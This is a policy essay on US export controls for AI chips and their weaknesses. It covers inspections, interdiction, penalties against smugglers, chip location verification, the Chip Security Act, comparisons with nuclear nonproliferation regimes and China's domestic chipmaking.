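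American officials cannot inspect a factory in China without the Chinese government's agreement, which often took a long time to get. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would put the customer on its Unverified List, which makes trade with that customer harder. After another 60 days, BIS could move the customer to the Entity List. China's commerce ministry became more cooperative, and that December BIS took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after completing checks. The threat works on customers who want to keep buying American goods, but a customer who needs only one delivery can ignore it.

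Even a completed visit can mislead inspectors. American inspectors, for example, were allegedly shown replica servers. A genuine machine may also do permitted work on the day of the visit and forbidden work afterwards.

BIS has few people to do this work. In recent years it has had fewer than 600 employees and made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide. It stations about a dozen export control officers abroad, and in 2023 one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The bureau also handles around 40,000 licence applications a year. Most of the roughly $2 trillion in goods that America exports annually needs no licence, but BIS has to find the illegal shipments among them.

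In June 2025, CNAS put the bureau's budget at $191 million. CNAS said enforcement funding had fallen in real terms, even though the controls on Russia and AI chips had added a great deal of work since 2022. The White House had asked for $313 million for the following year, and Congress granted only part of the increase.

AI chips are easier to inspect than the relays and converters in missiles, because thousands of them may sit in one building. A small inspectorate could therefore check a large share of them, provided it tests the machines as well as counting them.

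### Stopping shipments on the way

After Germany refused to license the aluminium tubing for North Korea in 2003, the exporter shipped 22 tonnes anyway, on a French ship from Hamburg. German officials found out in time, and the tubes were taken off the ship in Egypt. Interdiction can stop a delivery that has got past every earlier control, but only if someone knows which ship to look for.

Governments that intercept a shipment also need a legal reason to keep the cargo. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, a ship from North Korea, in the Arabian Sea and found Scud missiles under bags of cement. Yemen said it had bought them. No international rule forbade the sale, so the United States let the ship go.

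The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative the following May. Participating states promise to stop shipments related to weapons of mass destruction, share intelligence and hold joint exercises, but the initiative gives them no new legal powers. A warship generally still needs permission to board a foreign ship on the high seas from the state where that ship is registered. The United States has signed agreements with eleven such states, including Panama and Liberia, to get that permission quickly.

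But permission may not be enough. In 2011 an American destroyer followed the *Light*, a North Korean ship suspected of carrying missile technology to Myanmar. The ship was registered in Belize, which agreed to a search, but the captain refused to let the Americans board, and they did not force their way on. Under pressure, the ship eventually turned back to North Korea, but outsiders never learned what it was carrying. States have much more authority in their own waters. In 2013 Panama stopped another North Korean ship on suspicion of drug smuggling and found fighter aircraft and missile equipment under sacks of Cuban sugar.

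These methods are less useful for AI chips. An eight-chip server can travel as ordinary air freight, and CNAS reports that smugglers have relabelled shipments as tea or toys. The Proliferation Security Initiative covers weapons of mass destruction and missiles, and no UN resolution forbids the sale of AI chips to China. A third country therefore has little reason to seize the chips unless the shipment breaks its own law. Seizures are most likely to succeed before the goods leave the exporting country. In the investigation that led to Hao Global's guilty plea, American authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

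### What penalties cost and what smuggling earns

Sanctions help only once investigators know whom to target, and they fail when a company changes its name faster than banks update their lists, as Li Fangwei's did. Threatening the banks can be more effective. A US executive order in December 2023 exposed foreign banks to sanctions if they handled trade that supplied Russia's arms industry. The order backed up the warning that reportedly preceded the collapse in India's deliveries to Russia.

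Prosecution usually requires an arrest. Of the three men prosecutors charged in the Supermicro case in March 2026, one is still a fugitive, and so is the Chinese executive they added to the indictment in December. Prosecution is also slow. The first charges came almost a year after the shipments of spring 2025, and the servers could have been running all that time. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear, so a conviction may come after most of their useful life is over.

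American law allows severe penalties. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can also impose an administrative penalty of twice the value of the transaction without a criminal trial. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, which would allow a penalty of $240 million. CNAS calculates that several cases from 2024 could each have brought in more than $200 million in penalties, which exceeds the bureau's annual budget.

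Regulators do sometimes impose large penalties. In 2023 the American company Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling $1.1 billion worth of hard drives to Huawei. BIS said the penalty was more than twice the company's estimated profit on the sales.

We can estimate how likely such a penalty has to be before smuggling stops paying. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that servers with eight B200s sold in China for about 50 per cent more than in the United States. A smuggler who buys $100 million of servers would then make about $50 million, before paying intermediaries and other costs. The maximum administrative penalty would be $200 million. If *p* is the chance of having to pay it, the expected penalty exceeds the profit when

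*p* × $200 million > $50 million, or *p* > 25 per cent.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that investigators have detected about a quarter of smuggled chips, which seems to put the trade near break-even. But detection often leads only to a newspaper story or a charge that has not been tested in court, and a shell company can close before anyone collects a fine. The chance of paying the maximum fine is therefore almost certainly far below 25 per cent. A company like Seagate has much more to lose than a shell company because it has assets and customers in the United States. Individuals may fear prison more than a fine, but the research on deterrence that Salisbury cites suggests that catching more of them would deter smuggling more than lengthening their sentences would.

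That takes money. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, more than double the $55 million a year that BIS had for enforcement. CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), an opinion piece by Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, puts federal spending on policing export controls in 2025 at $122 million. The $55 million and $122 million figures probably cover different years and activities. Even at $122 million a year, one more penalty of Seagate's size would pay for more than two years of enforcement.

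Burnham also urges the government not to drop prosecutions in return for trade concessions from Beijing. If smugglers came to expect such deals, they would have even less reason to fear being caught.

### How a reply can show where a chip is

Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. A tracker can reveal a shipment's route, but a smuggler who finds it can remove it. Location verification instead uses the chip itself to check where it is.

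The chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is new each time. The server also measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, so

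maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the chip can be no farther away than

300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km.

It could be in Malaysia or much of Indonesia, but not on Hainan, the Chinese island province almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

Real networks are slower than this. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its full speed, cables rarely run straight, data waits in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. A chip in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, might take 30 milliseconds to reply over a congested connection. The formula then gives a maximum distance of 4,500 kilometres, about as far as Beijing. That limit is still correct, but it no longer rules out China. Operators can reduce this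 problem by repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply, and by placing landmark servers close to the data centres.

Delaying a chip's reply to a landmark server can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. A smuggler in Shenzhen cannot make the reply reach a server in Singapore faster than light, but might extract the chip's key and put it in a machine near that server. Keeping the chip offline would be easier. A missing reply is a warning sign, but chips that are broken or in storage don't reply either.

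Replica servers would fail this test because they have no key to sign with. But a chip's location does not show who owns it, who is renting it or what it is calculating. A reply from Johor looks the same whether the customer is a local bank or a Chinese weapons institute. The data centre has to investigate its customers to tell them apart, as BIS's November 2026 rule requires.

### The Chip Security Act

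CNAS recommended in 2025 that chip designers add location verification in software, and that BIS make periodic proof of location a condition of importing the chips. A U.S. Senate bill introduced that year would have required location verification within 180 days of becoming law.

The proposal has since become more flexible. A June 2026 version, Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce secretary 210 days to report on suitable methods, 270 days to propose rules and a year to bring in the requirement. Advanced data-centre chips would then need a "chip security mechanism" whenever a company exported or re-exported them, or transferred them within a foreign country.

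That term covers more than a signed reply. Subject to the secretary's rules, companies could use periodic on-site audits, or statements from an American or other reliable operator that every chip is accounted for. BIS could keep a record of each chip's location and end user. The final rule could also require companies to report chips that fail a check, including those that show signs of tampering.

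Huizenga's text does not direct the secretary to require a kill switch, a function that disables chips outside a permitted area, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, the secretary could waive the requirements under certain conditions, such as an undue burden on American competitiveness.

If BIS accepts audits alone, it will rely on the kind of inspection that the replica servers were allegedly built to defeat. The requirement would also do little about chips that smugglers have already taken to China.

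The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill. Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures, and that they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

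Foster has an interest in saying that his bill is workable, but Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, is separate evidence that basic tracking is possible. The tool lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. The association's word "untested" is harder to dismiss, because customers who install Fleet Intelligence want it to work, whereas a smuggler would try to defeat any tracking. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have an operating licence, verified before they could connect.

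Tracking could also create security risks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where sensitive American systems are, or disable them. Huizenga's version partly addresses this, since it does not direct the secretary to require anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity, and it exempts chips inside the United States. But the exempt chips could still have the flaw if manufacturers put the same software on every chip they sell.

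### Three measures in the defence bill

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to include the Chip Security Act and two other measures in the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). All three measures are in the final House version, released on 8 December. That version would impose new requirements on businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*), though the details may differ from Huizenga's text.

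The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. It would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwells to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The January 2026 licensing policy already excluded Blackwells, so the ban would mainly stop the administration from adding them to it.

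The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the bill, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can currently buy. He said it would also make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips, which would put into law the kind of control that BIS introduced in November.

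As of 9 December 2026, none of the three had become law. The House had not yet voted on its version, although a vote was possible that week. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released its negotiated text on the same day as the House, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two versions still differed. Both chambers have to pass the same text before it goes to the president. The Business Times expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, but in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying effort that got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill.

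## Where the comparison with weapons technology holds and fails

The bills before Congress would control AI chips with several methods that governments developed for weapons technology, including tracking items after sale and pressuring allied suppliers. How well those methods suit chips depends on practical facts such as how many companies make an item and how much of it a buyer needs. The table compares four kinds of item from earlier sections. Its entries are rough judgements where no counts exist.

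| | Centrifuge parts | Drone electronics | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each listed dual-use nuclear item | Many, though few for some chips | One to three companies at many production steps | A few leading developers, but anyone with a copy can pass it on |
| Volume traded | Small for specialised parts | Enormous | Millions of chips a year | Unlimited downloads of open models |
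| Civilian demand | Low for specialised parts, high for materials and machine tools | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| Ease of copying | Feasible for a good workshop with time to learn | Hard for the best chips, but substitutes often work | Extremely hard | Almost free |
| Useful life | Many years | Years in stock, then one flight | A few years at the frontier | The file lasts indefinitely, but better models soon appear |
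| Quantity needed to matter | Parts for thousands of machines | Dozens of parts per drone, for thousands of drones | Thousands to train a leading model, as few as eight to run one | One copy |

### The same middlemen and the same blind spots

Chip smugglers rely on intermediaries much as Khan's network did. Company-1 allegedly did for them what trading companies in Dubai had done for Libya. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds a similar pattern in commercial spyware, where brokers and resellers reportedly helped the business grow despite regional export controls. In both the Khan and chip cases, the United States has also depended on other governments. It needed an Italian port to unload the *BBC China*, and it needs Malaysian officials to search a warehouse in Johor.

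It is also hard to tell from a lawful sale how the technology will later be used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that chip controls depend on abilities they do not themselves provide: checking the end user after the sale, noticing diversion through third countries, and stopping a banned customer from renting the same computing power or combining many weaker chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology in California, see this problem in the H200 licences, which forbid unauthorised remote use although American officials have few ways to check chips already in China. Chinese policy also encourages civilian companies and the army to share technology, so it can be hard to tell which uses are military.

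### Few factories, large quantities and short lives

The difference that most favours chip controls is the small number of producers. The manufacturer counts in the table come from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025). According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the memory that goes with them. Very few states could make anything like an H100, whereas Kemp concluded that nearly all could build a simple centrifuge. Governments that control the factories can therefore limit supply far more tightly than the Nuclear Suppliers Group ever could, at least until the chips reach a distributor.

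Chip controls can also be narrow. Belfield cites an estimate that roughly one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip. A licence requirement for those chips does not affect cars and routers, whereas one for voltage converters would.

Quantity matters because a company at the frontier needs more and better chips every year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The 660,000 that smugglers may have brought into China by the end of 2025 equal about 3 per cent of that. So even large-scale smuggling may leave a country well behind.

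The same 660,000 smuggled chips look more worrying if the aim is to deny China a particular capability. Training DeepSeek's V3 reportedly took 2.8 million hours of chip time. If all the smuggled chips could be linked, they could do that much work in little more than four hours. A weapons laboratory that needs one good model, rather than the world's best, could manage with a tiny fraction of them. Chip controls are therefore better at preserving a lead than at keeping a rival below a fixed level of capability.

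Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations overtake them quickly. Recent experience only partly supports this. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in late 2024, before American controls on HBM took effect, and that Huawei will not use up its share until 2026. By that estimate, Huawei's stockpile will have lasted nearly two years.

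Model weights have almost none of the features that make chips controllable, since anyone with a copy and a suitable server can use them.

### Chips as enriched uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case for controlling chips. It argued that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centres are visible, sellers can refuse a customer, officials can count chips, and few companies make them. It also compared AI training with uranium enrichment, since both need a scarce input and a large facility. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) went further and proposed to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", which would mean knowing where every high-end chip is.

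The comparison is loose. Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they are the equipment used to make the product. That product, a trained model, can be copied without limit, unlike the uranium that a bomb uses up. The computing power needed for a given level of AI performance also keeps falling as methods improve, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same.

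Chatham House argues that Washington treats chips as a permanent chokepoint, although developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and design. Its main example, DeepSeek, only partly supports this, because DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips. Better algorithms also help American companies, which can run them on more hardware. But if the aim is to deny a fixed capability, the critics are right that a given limit on chips achieves less each year, because reaching that capability takes less computing power. Belfield accepts that proposals based on computing power would be much less attractive if large algorithmic gains reduced the need for it.

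### No treaty behind the chip controls

The nuclear supplier groups help enforce a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, which nearly every country has made. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counts only ten states that have not given up nuclear weapons by treaty, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of those as nuclear powers. Iraq and Libya had made the promise and broke it when they tried to build a bomb. Chip export controls enforce no such promise, because China has never agreed to do without advanced chips.

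Chip controls rest mainly on American law and on allied governments, such as the Dutch and the Japanese, that restrict their own makers of chipmaking equipment. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how the AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into three tiers, with preferential access for eighteen close allies. But the United States government both wrote and abandoned that rule on its own.

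China objects that the controls are unlawful and unfair. In December 2022 it filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization, accusing the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese industry. The United States replied that the organisation has no authority to judge security measures. China has made a similar complaint through its UN resolutions on "undue restrictions".

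These objections have some force. The multilateral regimes' controls apply to every destination, whereas SIPRI notes that the United States openly uses its own to keep its technological lead. The Trump administration has also used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks, which makes them harder to defend as security measures. But China does much the same. According to SIPRI, China has controlled exports of critical minerals and processing technology since 2023, and has used these controls to retaliate against American tariffs and to punish Japan for remarks about Taiwan.

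Belfield replies that a chip regime doesn't need most of the world to agree. The companies at the tightest bottlenecks in chip production are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so agreement among those five governments would be enough. Belfield proposes that they sign a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries that accepted inspections and safety rules from a new international AI agency could import large numbers of advanced chips. China could in principle qualify, an option the 2022 controls didn't give it. Belfield concedes that such an agreement might look as unequal as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that big buyers such as the United Arab Emirates could resent it.

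Belfield's argument is convincing about production but weaker about diversion. Five governments can decide what leaves the factories, but to find a missing server they need help from hubs that had no say in the rules. Belfield also wrote in 2024 that most assessments considered smuggling relatively small, but later evidence has made those assessments outdated.

The group would also lose influence if another supplier appeared. Huawei has few chips to spare for now, but The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that it is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt.

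### What China can make itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s in computing power. As a share of Nvidia's output, that is

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 per cent.

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and on average each has six to seven times the computing power.

Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's chip output. SemiAnalysis had forecast that SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, would have enough capacity by the end of 2025. But Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and about 510,000 will depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

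By then the memory shortage should be easing, and the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more. Epoch AI expects them to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

These forecasts involve a lot of guesswork, especially about smuggled memory. They also measure only arithmetic. Huawei does better on memory speed, and it plans to connect up to 8,192 chips in one system to make up for their individual weakness. But its software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete the run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei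 processor, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware.

Chinese reports are more upbeat. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei expects to launch its next processor in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, but an earlier launch does not provide more memory. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese companies supplied more than half of China's AI chip market by July 2026. That share is a poor measure of catching up, because Washington and Beijing have both kept Nvidia's chips out of the market.

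China's progress in chipmaking equipment is uneven. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, two of the main steps in making a chip. KLA mainly makes inspection equipment, so this is a modest benchmark. Chinese toolmakers are much further behind in lithography, at five machines a year against ASML's 130.

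China has at least moved beyond prototypes in the older deep-ultraviolet lithography. It began producing its own immersion machines in 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). In November the Shanghai toolmaker SMEE claimed that more than 90 per cent of the key components in its wafer-printing machines were Chinese, according to *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (DIGITIMES, 2026).

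Extreme-ultraviolet lithography is further off. A Shanghai start-up has shown a 15-watt light source, but it is still three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's production machines use sources of several hundred watts. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) is similarly cautious about China's progress.

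### Delay or acceleration?

Controls can speed up a rival industry by giving it customers. A Chinese developer that cannot buy Nvidia chips has to buy from Huawei. The purchase helps pay for Huawei's next design, and the developer's engineers find faults in Huawei's software. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a warning from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that Chinese companies are designing American parts out of their products. It also cites a review of historical studies that found no substantial evidence that Cold War controls had much effect on Soviet technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests expanding the controls but acknowledges that this might accelerate China's chip supply.

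The evidence that the controls cause delay is more direct. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls, which limit its access to high-bandwidth memory and keep SMIC from buying the lithography machines it needs to make denser chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, though Chinese companies adapted with more efficient models and software.

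China wanted to make its own chips before the controls began. The government set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad restrictions on AI chips. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and won it more customers, but they also took away equipment and parts it needed.

China struggles most with advanced lithography and HBM. Both are under export controls, but they are also among the hardest things in the industry to make, so China might have struggled with them anyway. Huawei's purchases are better evidence that the controls have held China back. Its leading chip in 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies, and Huawei probably wouldn't have gone to such trouble to get them if it could have made equivalents at home. So far the controls seem to have delayed China's output more than they accelerated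 it. That may not last into the 2030s, since Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits to get around its lack of advanced lithography, and most of the machines for bonding two layers are not under export controls.

### Tighter controls, controlled sales or an agreement

Supporters of tighter controls want to keep China's shortage of computing power as severe as possible. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the H200 is far better for training than any other chip available in China. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. Those chips would provide about as much computing power as Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The shortage is large enough that American licensing decisions matter a great deal. But tighter controls also make smuggling more profitable and depend on allies' patience. Chatham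 House warns that Washington's frequent policy changes already leave those allies unsure what to plan for.

Supporters of controlled sales, including the Trump administration and Nvidia, argue that China will remain dependent on American technology if it can keep buying it. The sales also fund American research and take customers away from Huawei. Huawei needs feedback from customers to improve its software, which strengthens the argument for sales. The argument resembles the case for selling reactor fuel to a country so that it has less reason to enrich its own uranium.

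But a reactor soon needs more fuel, whereas an H200 keeps working for years after the seller cuts off supplies. The policy also works only if the buyer is willing to remain dependent. Tang and Tran report that Beijing has made some import approvals conditional on buying Chinese chips as well, and has told companies to avoid foreign chips unless they really need them. They conclude that the H200s may help China through its shortage while domestic production grows. On present evidence, that outcome is more likely than lasting dependence.

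Others want limits that China accepts too. Baker studied whether inspectors could verify such limits, using nuclear treaties as a model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and watch the declared sites. Tips from intelligence agencies help them look for secret ones. Early inspections missed Iraq's secret programme, but the stronger system that followed has had no known major failure. Baker argued that inspectors could count AI chips in a similar way, for roughly the same direct cost as nuclear inspections or less. Engineers would first have to find ways to check chips without exposing companies' secrets, and governments would have to start with a limited system they could later expand.

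Baker also noted that uranium enrichment releases detectable particles, while AI training leaves no comparable trace. And states negotiated nuclear inspections after seeing what the weapons could do, whereas some AI risks were still speculative in 2023.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites two discouraging precedents: nobody has ever used the "challenge inspections" that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and has been notoriously violated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* urges governments to start tracking chips now, because existing chips lack sophisticated built-in means of verification. The location checks in the Chip Security Act could become the limited first system that Baker had in mind, but Congress designed them to keep chips from China, and China has not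 agreed to them.

An agreement could also collapse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. The proposal would also deny non-members remote access to chips, so, like Belfield's, it relies on export controls as an incentive to join. Selling large numbers of H200s before any negotiation would weaken that incentive.

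SIPRI suggests the much smaller step of having the three non-nuclear regimes review China's old membership applications. This might encourage China to bring its controls closer to the common lists, though SIPRI admits that it would be very difficult at present. Because the regimes decide by consensus, membership would also let China veto adding AI chips to those lists.
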